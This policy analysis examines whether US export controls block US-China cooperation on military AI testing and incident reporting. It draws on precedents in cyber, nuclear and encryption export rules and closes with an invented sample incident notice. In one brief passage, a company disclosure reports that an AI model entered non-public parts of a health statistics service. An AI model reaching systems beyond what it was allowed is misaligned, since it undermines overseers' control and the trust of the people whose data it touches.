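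The members had run three joint tests by the middle of 2025. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an open model from Meta on its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to invent answers. The third tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. An important aim was to learn why two laboratories testing the same model might get different results, for example because one gives an agent more attempts at a task. A military testing standard would have to specify such details.

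China was not a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, partly to deal with foreign institutes, but this did not make China part of the network. Export law does not explain its absence well, because the EAR do not cover published weights or published test methods, and the network's first joint test used an open model. The members chose whom to invite. Institutes can also test Chinese models without China's cooperation. In September 2025 the American institute published its own evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download.

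### Could civilian standards serve as common ground?

American and Chinese engineers already write civilian AI standards together, and the two militaries might be able to adopt some of the vocabulary and basic methods for reporting results. If both navies calculated error rates in the same way, each would at least understand what the other meant by a 4% error rate.

Differing definitions can also cause problems. The main ISO/IEC standard on AI terms reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or intended area of use without outside control. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A boat that fired at whatever its software selected would meet the Pentagon's definition but might not meet the ISO/IEC one.

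A bigger difficulty is that civilian tests usually don't account for anyone trying to make the system fail. A navy has to test against deliberate deception, such as an enemy crew rearranging its deck lights to hide its ship, and neither navy is likely to give such revealing tests to a committee that includes the other.

Civilian standards are more promising where warships have to behave like other ships. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea apply to warships as well as merchant vessels, and the International Maritime Organization, to which the United States and China both belong, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. A civilian test of whether an uncrewed boat slows down and keeps clear in fog would cover behaviour the rules already require of both navies. Each navy could run the test at home and announce that its boats had passed. The other navy could not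 check the result, but its captains would see how the boats behaved at sea.

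## Are US restrictions what holds back agreements on military AI?

US restrictions probably don't hold back most of the agreements that governments have discussed. A pledge to keep humans in control, a code of conduct or an incident alert without details reveals almost nothing that US law protects, yet the United States and China have often refused to sign such agreements. The restrictions matter more once specialists have to explain how they test a weapon or why it failed. Neither government seems to have asked its military specialists to do that yet, so it is hard to know how much the law would hinder them.

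Some writers believe US restrictions block cooperation, while others believe they bring China to negotiate. The restrictions may also matter little compared with Taiwan, Chinese secrecy, American hostility to global rules and the nature of AI.

### Do the restrictions block cooperation?

US law could block cooperation by keeping the people who understand the technology out of the talks. The best evidence comes from other fields. Many American engineers went quiet in standards meetings after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and Loral's $20 million penalty gave later engineers a good reason to consult a lawyer before helping a Chinese institute. Diplomats can negotiate without engineers, but they would have trouble judging whether a proposed test for uncrewed boats is sound.

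This effect would be hard to detect. If a drone maker's lawyer advises an engineer to skip a workshop in Singapore, the decision leaves no refused licence or failed talks as evidence, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence against the effect. But some experts have kept talking. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, a period that includes every major chip control since 2022.

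An American sanction once stopped a meeting between defence ministers. In 2018 the United States sanctioned Li Shangfu, who ran the Chinese military's equipment department, for buying Russian aircraft and missiles. Li became defence minister in March 2023, and that May China refused an American request for him to meet Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, at a conference in Singapore. Li lost his post in October, and talks between the two militaries resumed within months. However, his successor also refused to meet Austin in November 2024, although he was not under US sanctions, and China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

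The restrictions might also do harm by convincing Beijing that talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back. In May 2026 Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group, who holds this view, criticised a memo in which Anthropic called for both tighter chip controls and safety talks. The news site Domino Theory quotes his warning that describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes would make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, he makes the stronger claim that US policy has blocked an international system for AI safety, because no such system can work without China.

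Chinese officials object to the controls, but their grievance over access to technology is older than the policy that Triolo blames. They complained about the controls at the Geneva talks in 2024, and in November 2026 a Chinese spokesman called the new chip rule "economic coercion" that went against the two countries' understandings, according to PTI's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). China also sponsors a UN resolution on access to technology for peaceful uses, which the General Assembly first adopted in December 2021, ten months before the first broad chip controls. When it passed again in December 2026, the foreign ministry criticised countries that build technological barriers, according to the headline of CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026).

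Saying that US restrictions blocked agreement also overstates their effect. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI, at a summit in Britain. The US had introduced its chip controls a year earlier and tightened them two weeks before the summit.

### Do they bring China to the table?

Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, thinks China is talking because it is behind. According to Domino Theory, he said in May 2026 that he doubted the talks would be the same if China were as far ahead as the United States is. He did not say how much of the American lead comes from export controls.

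Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who wants tighter controls alongside safety talks, argues that a bigger lead would let the United States choose the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. He suspects that Beijing sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions on chips. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their products out and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from tighter controls.

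Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who calls the controls "an act of aggression", would consider relaxing them in exchange for an agreement on AI safety. This approach also treats the controls as leverage, but it conflicts with McGuire's plan because the United States cannot both withhold the chips from China to protect its lead and give China access to them in exchange for an agreement.

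Export controls have won the US a concession from China before. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to subsidiaries at least half-owned by listed companies. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, each government suspended its new measure for a year, but neither accepted any limit on its weapons in return. In the 2026 AI talks the negotiators kept chips off the agenda, so a bargain like Mallaby's was not on offer.

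It is difficult to test whether an American lead brings China to talks, because the United States has been ahead throughout and there is no period of Chinese lead for comparison. The United States has loosened the controls several times, including in January 2026, four months before Beijing agreed to resume talks. That timing fits Triolo's view slightly better, though McGuire could answer that China still lacked the best chips. The commitments of 2026 also required China to give up very little, and a government does not need to be under much pressure to accept a channel for reporting accidents.

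### What can the timing of new controls show?

If new controls wrecked cooperation, Chinese officials should have cancelled meetings or rejected agreements soon after each one. The dates mostly show otherwise.

| US step | What came next | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first broad chip controls | Biden and Xi meet in Bali but agree nothing on AI | 38 days |
| 17 October 2023: tighter chip controls | China signs the Bletchley Declaration | 15 days |
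| 17 October 2023: the same controls | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | 29 days |
| 7 May 2024: some licences for sales to Huawei cancelled | Geneva talks on AI, with no joint statement | 7 days |
| 2 December 2024: more chip controls | No more official AI talks under Biden | – |
| 8 September 2026: accusation of industrial-scale distillation | The two governments announce an AI dialogue and incident channel | About 17 days |
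| 16 November 2026: rule on Chinese use of chips abroad | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and Bessent reports an agreement on military decisions | 3 days |

The Shenzhen case is the most striking. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule and directed its release, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Treasury has also led the American side of the AI talks, so Chinese officials dealt with the same department on both subjects. They condemned the rule on 17 November, and Xi received Trump two days later.

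These dates show that new controls do not always stop China from meeting American officials or accepting a general commitment. They do not show that the controls helped, or what China would have offered without them. It might have agreed in Geneva to a joint statement or a second round of talks. China also had its own reasons to go ahead in Shenzhen, where it was hosting leaders from across the Asia-Pacific region.

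Some of the pattern could be coincidence. If Washington took steps against Chinese technology at random times, averaging one every two months, about 40% of summits would still fall within a month after such a step.

A summit can also prompt a new control, since Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before he meets Chinese leaders. Domestic politics mattered in November too, because the press had reported that the Commerce Department was failing to stop chip smuggling. The damage from a control may also take longer to appear than any of these gaps. On 20 November, analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs could still strain relations after the summit.

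### Do rivals agree when no secrets are involved?

US law barely restricts agreements that reveal no secrets, so they are a better test than dates. If the restrictions were the main obstacle, rivals should be able to sign these agreements fairly easily.

In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI for its intended uses and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not have to show anyone the test results. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the State Department removed this before launching the final text that November. By April 2025, 55 countries had endorsed the declaration, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on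 Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. China and Russia were not among them. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the declaration or done much to promote it.

Camp and Bachman list several obstacles to cooperation, including competition between the US and Chinese AI industries, different values, and a dispute over the role of the United Nations. China generally wants the UN to lead on AI rules, while the United States under Biden preferred to write a text and invite others to join it.

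#### The summits on responsible military AI

A series of international summits known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) produced three documents, none of them binding.

| Summit | States that backed the document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

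The Hague document was a general call to use military AI responsibly, and China signed it four months after the first broad chip controls. The Seoul document was more specific and included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China attended but did not back it. Xi accepted a similar commitment with Biden two months later, so that commitment alone cannot explain China's objection. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states signed in A Coruña. None of the three documents required anyone to share technical data.

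#### The votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI on 24 December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It already had a separate series of resolutions on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported the 2023 vote on those in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, and has also published the results for 2024, 2025 and 2026. These are votes in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, except for the 2026 figure, which may come from a later stage.

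| Subject | Date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons | November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons | Autumn 2026 | 163 | – | – |
| Military AI in general | November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI in general | November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

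*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for the general resolution on military AI in 2024, then voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The president had changed between the two votes, but US law on sharing military technology barely had, and the Trump administration had dropped one major export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule.

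In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said it would reject any UN effort to control AI. It said such efforts would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, but it welcomed engagement with other countries outside the UN. It did not mention protecting secrets. A delegation might not admit to that motive, but the resolution only encouraged states to discuss the risks and asked the UN to hold a three-day meeting.

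The United States did not attend that meeting, held in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). In February it had voted against a UN scientific panel on AI, joined only by Paraguay (Associated Press, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*, 2026). The general resolution on military AI passed for a third year that autumn (Korean Culture and Information Service, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026).

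Opposition was broader on nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists eight states that voted against the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, including France and the United Kingdom but not China. France and the United Kingdom are close American allies, and US controls on technology for China do not explain their votes.

#### The weapons convention

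The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. It has 128 members, including the United States, China and Russia, and any of them can block a decision. In September 2026 they still agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Existing restrictions therefore did not prevent the three rivals from agreeing on terminology.

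They made much less progress on limits. Before the convention's review conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. Nearly 100 countries supported such negotiations (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). After talking through the final night, the members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, without saying whether it would be binding.

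Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, blames Russia for much of this. He told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and later had the words "prohibitions and restrictions" removed. Campaigners also blamed the United States. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes both countries' resistance to a simpler motive, the desire for more freedom to develop these weapons. A country with that aim would resist limits even if it could share all its test results.

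### China's own reasons for holding back

China has twice suspended security talks with the United States in recent years, both times citing Taiwan. In August 2022 it cancelled three sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island. On 17 July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control, saying that repeated American arms sales to Taiwan had ruined the political atmosphere. The two governments had held only one round of these talks, in November 2023.

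China may have used Taiwan as an excuse for not discussing arms control in 2024. American officials had already complained that China gave no substantive answer to their proposals for reducing nuclear risks. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and has long refused to discuss limits on them. The State Department's spokesman said China was following Russia, which also refuses to discuss arms control while its wider relationship with the United States is bad.

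By comparison, China has usually answered chip controls with trade measures. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington tightened the controls, Beijing banned sales to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It did not withdraw the statement on nuclear weapons and AI that Xi agreed with Biden less than three weeks earlier. China does not appear to have broken off an official security dialogue over chip controls alone. This is evidence against Triolo's view, although officials who resent the controls can stay in a dialogue and say very little.

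Some exchange also continues when talks are suspended. In September 2024, two months after suspending the nuclear talks, China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific and gave the United States some notice beforehand, which the Pentagon welcomed. China could give the timing of the launch without revealing how the missile worked.

Chinese military secrecy would limit deeper exchanges even without US restrictions. Chinese officials have long argued that openness about military forces favours the stronger country, because a weaker one depends more on keeping its rival uncertain. This is close to Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, seen from the weaker side. China's revised law on state secrets, in force since May 2024, also covers "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked. A Chinese engineer who discussed how her institute tests boats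 in fog could face a risk at least as serious as her American counterpart would.

In October 2026 China published Announcement No. 48, which contained draft export controls on frontier AI, the most advanced models. If the final rules cover technical information about models, an exchange of testing methods might need permission from both the US and Chinese governments. The draft could therefore affect later talks, but it came too late to explain why earlier ones achieved so little. It also makes it harder for Beijing to argue that controlling AI exports is hostile in itself. China had already restricted some AI exports in August 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its control list while Washington was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business.

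China's position on autonomous weapons has been cautious as well. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on their use, but defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Under one criterion, a weapon counted only if nobody could stop it once it had started. Almost any navy would want to be able to recall its autonomous boats, so the ban would cover almost none of them.

### Would AI be hard to limit without any restrictions?

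Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a reason to think so in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of how technology affects arms control. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, but they argue that whether this is a problem depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy.

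If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to get close to catch a violation. If the technology is everywhere, getting close exposes many things that have nothing to do with the agreement. The combinations look like this:

| | Found in few places | Found throughout military and civilian life |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Distant monitoring is enough | Distant monitoring is usually enough, so little else is exposed |
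| **Military use hard to recognise** | Close inspection is necessary but reveals little else | Close inspection is necessary and reveals a great deal |

The same uranium enrichment centrifuges can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside the plants. But a country has only a few such plants, and inspecting them does not reveal unrelated military secrets, such as how its navy communicates. Vaynman and Volpe compared the technologies behind modern weapons and found that agreements generally depended on both how easily military and civilian uses could be told apart and how widely the technology was used. Cooperation was hardest when the uses were difficult to distinguish and the technology was widespread.

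Most military AI is hard to separate from AI used for other purposes. Software that recognises ships can help a coastguard find a missing yacht or help a patrol boat choose a target, and the code may be nearly identical. The armed forces also use AI for supplies, maintenance, intelligence and planning, often on the same computers and sometimes with models from companies that serve hospitals and banks. An inspector checking how a boat chooses its targets might therefore also need to see the data centre that sends its updates, and that data centre could serve many other purposes.

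The theory therefore predicts that the United States and China would struggle to agree on verified limits even if Congress repealed every export control. Each government would refuse to open its data centres because of what the other's inspectors might see there.

The prediction does not apply equally to every kind of agreement. A rule about how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship covers behaviour a captain can see, so it belongs nearer the top of the table. A promise about nuclear launch covers few systems but is very hard to check. The agreements governments have reached since 2024 avoid the difficulty because none includes inspections.

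The theory also applies less to confidence-building measures, which may need no inspections. It cannot explain why China and the United States took until September 2026 to announce a channel for AI incidents. Integration is also partly a choice. A navy could put the part of the software that releases weapons on a separate computer, leaving an inspector less to examine, but it would have to accept the cost of building its boats that way.

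### What would change if the restrictions disappeared?

The effect of the restrictions is hard to separate from the effect of the rivalry that produced them. The United States relaxed the ITAR for Britain and Australia because it wanted to build weapons with them. If relations with China improved enough for engineers to discuss military testing, officials would probably relax some rules for China too. Cooperation would then increase as restrictions eased, even if the better relationship had caused both.

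The effect also depends on the agreement. If the US government lifted its legal restrictions but the two militaries still distrusted each other, the likely results would be these:

| Agreement | Effect of lifting the restrictions | Obstacle that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge on human control | Almost none | What "control" means, and whether each side wants the limit |
| Bare incident alert | Almost none | Which incidents count, and whether anyone answers |
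| Explanation of a software fault | Some | Fear that the other side will exploit the fault |
| Exchange of military test methods | Probably the largest | Chinese secrecy, and the risk of improving a rival's weapons |
| Verified limit on AI weapons | Small | Inspections that expose other secrets |

The restrictions probably matter most for test methods, because the other obstacles are weaker there. An American engineer could describe a new way to test recognition software in fog without revealing where her own boats fail. Her Chinese counterparts might well want to hear it, but to tell them she would currently need a licence that the State Department has a policy of refusing.

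This assessment rests on the public record, which contains little about military talks. A refused licence for a joint test, or legal advice to a contractor against joining a delegation, would be strong evidence that the law itself was stopping cooperation. The most useful evidence about the chip controls would be a specific Chinese offer, such as one to compare methods for testing uncrewed boats if Washington withdrew the November rule. None of the cited critics of the controls describes such an offer.

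## Can exceptions let safety information through without passing on capability?

They can, if officials can describe the safety information without also describing what makes the technology powerful. US regulators have tried such exceptions for hacking tools, nuclear reactors and encryption. The exceptions for software flaws and reactor safety have lasted. For encryption, regulators never found a workable way to separate the two kinds of information, and they gave up most of the controls.

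### Reporting flaws in software

During the Arab Spring of 2011, it emerged that several governments had used Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree which weapons and dual-use goods to license. In 2013 the group, whose 41 members included the United States and Russia, agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software" (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The term means software that evades or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or run an outsider's instructions.

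The members controlled the products that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The trouble began because that technology includes know-how. A researcher who explains exactly how a flaw lets someone take over a computer gives the software's maker what it needs to repair the flaw, but also gives an attacker most of what he needs to use it.

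In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed export controls that would have covered "proprietary research" on software flaws and how to exploit them, with a licence required for every destination except Canada. Researchers most need to report flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, but the Bureau would normally have refused licences for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning the ability to attack those flaws.

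Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told BIS how this would affect his work. Many of his graduate students were foreign, so a conversation in his laboratory could have counted as a deemed export. Manufacturers let his group study electricity-grid equipment only under confidentiality agreements, so he could not rely on the exclusion for published work.

BIS tried to reassure researchers with 32 questions and answers, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). BIS said that information about a flaw and its causes would need no licence. Bratus replied that understanding the cause of an unknown flaw is what allows someone to exploit it, so BIS was exempting the same knowledge that it planned to refuse licences for. BIS would also have let researchers send samples of malicious code freely, but Bratus objected that without the analysis, every recipient would have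 to repeat the work.

BIS received almost 300 comments on the proposal. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned against the spyware trade, said in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that it lacked "strong and clear protections" for research. The Commerce Department dropped the proposal and in March 2016 promised to seek changes to the Wassenaar text. The other members refused the changes that December but agreed a year later.

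Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the US delegation, argued in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* (The Hill) that under the 2013 text, paperwork could have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. That delay is hypothetical, but HP did withdraw from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015, citing the difficulty of complying with the Wassenaar controls.

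#### The exclusions of 2017 and the US rule of 2021

The 2017 text excludes technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The US definition of vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Whether the exclusion applies therefore depends on who receives the information and why. An engineer can explain a flaw to the software's maker without a licence, but may need one to sell the same explanation to a spy agency.

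The United States adopted the exclusions in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), which took effect in March 2022. The rule also created a licence exception for exporting controlled cybersecurity tools to most countries, with tighter limits for government users in places such as China and Russia. An American who finds a flaw in a Chinese company's software can explain it to the company, or to a Chinese government team responsible for getting it fixed. She can also send the company a controlled tool to help it respond to an attack, but she would need a licence to send the same tool to the government team. The exception does not apply if she has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

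The definition of a government user caused the most difficulty. Microsoft complained that companies could not easily tell who was acting "on behalf of" a government, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Revisions Needed to Limit Impact of New BIS Cybersecurity Controls, Industry Says* (2021). An industry council still called the rule a "substantial" improvement on the 2015 proposal. Mayer Brown (2022) reports that BIS clarified the definition in May 2022 and closed a possible loophole in its older exception for encryption products.

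The distinction seems to have worked for researchers, but it has been less successful at keeping flaws from hostile governments. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, and the ministry's reports can reach Chinese intelligence. An American who warns a Chinese company may therefore also be warning the Chinese state before anyone has repaired the software. In August 2025, after hackers attacked its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese companies early code that demonstrates new flaws. It instead offered them a written description when it released the repair.

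The exclusion would not cover the patrol boat's software, because weapons software falls under the ITAR, which the 2021 rule left unchanged. Telling the Chinese navy about the fault would also not fit the definition of vulnerability disclosure, which covers reports to whoever can repair the flaw. The Chinese navy cannot repair an American boat, so it could use the information only to avoid setting off the fault or to set it off on purpose. The definition fits military AI best when both navies have built on the same open model and each has its own copy to fix.

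### Reactor safety

The Department of Energy controls American help to foreign civil nuclear programmes under its Part 810 regulations. Companies usually need the energy secretary's specific permission to help China or Russia. The eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* contains two faster routes for reactors under international safeguards. In a radiological emergency that endangers people nearby, a company may help if it notifies the department and hears no objection within 48 hours. For routine safety work on an existing reactor, it needs written approval, which the department has 45 days to give. Neither route covers the most sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment.

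The Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) defines operational safety as a reactor's ability to meet national or widely accepted international standards for preventing accidents and protecting people from radiation. Under this definition, an American may estimate how likely a Chinese reactor's cooling system is to fail. The department allows such risk assessments because the operator does not learn from them how to design a reactor or run it more efficiently.

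Companies wanted the safety route to cover more, and some argued that safety advice matters most while engineers are still designing a plant. In the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), officials refused to extend the route to new foreign reactors, because help with design and construction carries a much higher risk of spreading nuclear technology. They also rejected a broader definition of safety that would have included better designs and greater efficiency. These limits make it clear what counts as safety help, but they exclude advice at the stage when a design fault is cheapest to correct.

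Sharing nuclear expertise abroad without permission can lead to prison unless a safety exception applies, and testing software does not count as safety work just because it finds errors. In 2017 a court sentenced Allen Ho, an American engineer, to two years in prison for recruiting experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without permission. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison* lists verification and validation of reactor computer codes among the help he sought.

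The line between safety information and reactor design appears to have held. The department kept the fast routes when it rewrote the regulations in 2015, and there is no well-known case of a company using them to pass on a reactor design. A similar line would be harder to draw for AI. Reactor operators have agreed safety standards, but navies have none for recognition software. Officials can also tell an existing reactor from a new one because a reactor stays largely the same for decades. That distinction is harder to make for a boat's software, because engineers who correct it by retraining are both repairing the old model and building a new one.

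### Encryption

The United States treated most strong encryption as a weapon until November 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial products to the Commerce Department's control. Regulators first based the limits on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Companies could export 40-bit products fairly easily. They could export 56-bit products, whose keys are 65,536 times harder to guess, for two years if they planned a way for the authorities to recover keys.

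This line did not last. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. Foreign companies were already selling stronger products. The government lifted its export limits on 56-bit encryption later that year, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of encryption with any key length to most non-government customers after a technical review.

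In the 1990s, US regulators could not separate safety from capability in encryption because the same technology protects a bank's customers and hides a spy's messages. Weakening it for foreign users left everyone less safe. In 2015, researchers showed that many browsers and websites still supported the weak export-grade encryption of the 1990s, and that attackers could force them to use it. A numerical limit for AI could also go out of date. If the government exempted recognition software below a certain accuracy, for example, ordinary commercial products might exceed the limit within a year.

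### Proposals for AI

Most proposals for sharing AI safety information concern civilian models. The table shows what each approach would need to work for military systems.

| Proposal | Level | Legal authority | Main way it could leak or be abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance clearance of topics | 1–3 | Defense and State Departments; possibly a presidential waiver | A speaker drifts from a cleared topic into practical help |
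| Methods but not results | 3 | None if published; otherwise usually a licence | The method improves the rival's weapons |
| Joint tests on open models | 3–4 | Usually none; State Department if the work helps a military | Testers reveal new ways to get more out of a model |
| Third country or institute | 4, with only a yes or no passed on | Permission to send data to the intermediary, and again to pass it on | Spies or hackers reach the intermediary |
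| Track 2 talks | 1–3 | None for public information | Informal advice becomes assistance |
| Standard incident form | 1, rising to 5 | Approval of each field | False reports, or pressure to explain more |
| Statutory exception | 3–5 | Act of Congress | People label other information as safety information |

Advance clearance would let officials settle what speakers may say before anyone travels. On the topic of "testing in fog", for instance, a speaker might be allowed to describe published methods but not to give error rates or comment on Chinese results. MacCarthy and Schonander want a similarly narrow agenda for civilian models, including ways to keep a model inside a safe test environment.

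For military subjects that need a licence, the president could waive the Tiananmen suspension by reporting to Congress, as presidents did for individual satellites in the 1990s. An agreed agenda might also help each side decide whom to send. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024 while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade.

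McGuire thinks talks should seek more ambitious agreements that constrain China's AI and place modest limits on American AI. Triolo wants the governments to define red lines, including for autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both goals are premature.

Officials could also share **testing methods but not results**. Each side would explain how it tests and then run its own tests at home. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each side tests whether or not the other does. Parallel action avoids bargaining, but neither side learns whether the other ran the tests. RAND objects that good methods can strengthen a rival, and that objection is stronger for weapons than for chatbots.

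In **joint tests on open models**, American and Chinese engineers could run the same public recognition model on the same public photographs of ships, then work out why their scores differed. Neither side would have to expose its own software. MacCarthy and Schonander think the security of open models would benefit from joint work because it is an unsolved technical problem, but they would not use the talks to press China to stop releasing such models. But a public model may fail for different reasons from a patrol boat's model, which uses its own sensors and training data.

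A **third country or institute** could receive each side's results and tell the other only whether a system had passed, much as an information barrier does with plutonium measurements. US law would still apply, because sending ITAR data to an institute in Singapore is an export, and the institute would need US permission to pass the data to China.

In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes a civilian version. A neutral body would set standards for risks such as cyberattacks, and authorised auditors would test every model, including open Chinese ones. American websites that host foreign open models would have to check that the models had passed. The Chinese government might doubt the neutrality of auditors whose certificates controlled access to the American market.

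Track 2 talks need the least permission if participants keep to public information. Camp and Bachman want more engineers in them and a leading role for the US national laboratories, including their own employer, Sandia. Officials at a weapons laboratory would at least know which information is secret. Xiao favours meeting online or in third countries because experts fear that taking part could make it harder to travel or harm their institutions. She also notes that experts have much of the knowledge about advanced AI but governments have the authority to act, so good technical advice may have no effect.

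A **standard incident form** would settle in advance what a first warning should contain. Xiao proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to talk regularly. Companies already publish the kind of short account a form would need. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that a model had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The disclosure describes what happened and how serious it was without explaining how to repeat it.

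A statutory exception could cover information that a US agency sends to a foreign government about a system already in use, if the recipient needs it to avoid an accident and could not use it to build or improve its own systems. The Defense Department could have a fixed time to object, as with reactor emergencies. A statute would protect engineers better than informal approval, which another agency might later dispute, as happened with satellites. Shoker and colleagues identified the legal obstacle, but no one seems to have proposed such a law in detail. Opponents would probably point out that information needed to avoid an accident can also reveal an American weakness. Congress could limit this danger by excluding information about faults that the armed forces had not yet repaired.

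### A sample incident notice

Suppose the American patrol boat has turned towards the Chinese frigate and lost its radio link. A US official could send the notice below through the AI incident channel. All the details are invented. "Yes" means the entry would normally need neither an export licence nor declassification, though the official would still need authority to speak for the government.

| Field | Sample entry | Level | Could it go under present rules? |
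|---|---|---|---|
| **First message** | | | |
| Contact | Duty officer's name and telephone number | 1 | Yes |
| Time and place | 22:40 UTC, 14° N 116° E | 1 | Yes |
| Event | An uncrewed US patrol boat approached a Chinese frigate at speed | 1 | Yes |
| Intent | No US commander ordered the approach | 1 | Yes |
| Control | We cannot currently steer the boat | 1 | Defense Department permission |
| Weapons | The boat is armed but will not fire unless someone fires on it | 1 | Yes if the policy is public; otherwise Defense Department permission |
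| Request | Please stay 2 km away and do not board it | 1 | Yes |
| Precaution | Similar boats will stay 10 km from Chinese ships for 72 hours | 1 | Yes |
| **Follow-up** | | | |
| Type of cause | Software, not yet confirmed | 1–2 | Probably, if officials have cleared a list of categories |
| Test record | The software misidentifies 4% of warships in glare | 4 | State or Defense Department permission |
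| What went wrong | The software took the frigate for a fishing boat | 5 | Defense Department permission |
| Trigger | Low sun behind a certain pattern of deck lights | 5 | Defense Department permission |
| Repair | We have corrected the fault in all similar boats | 1 | Yes |

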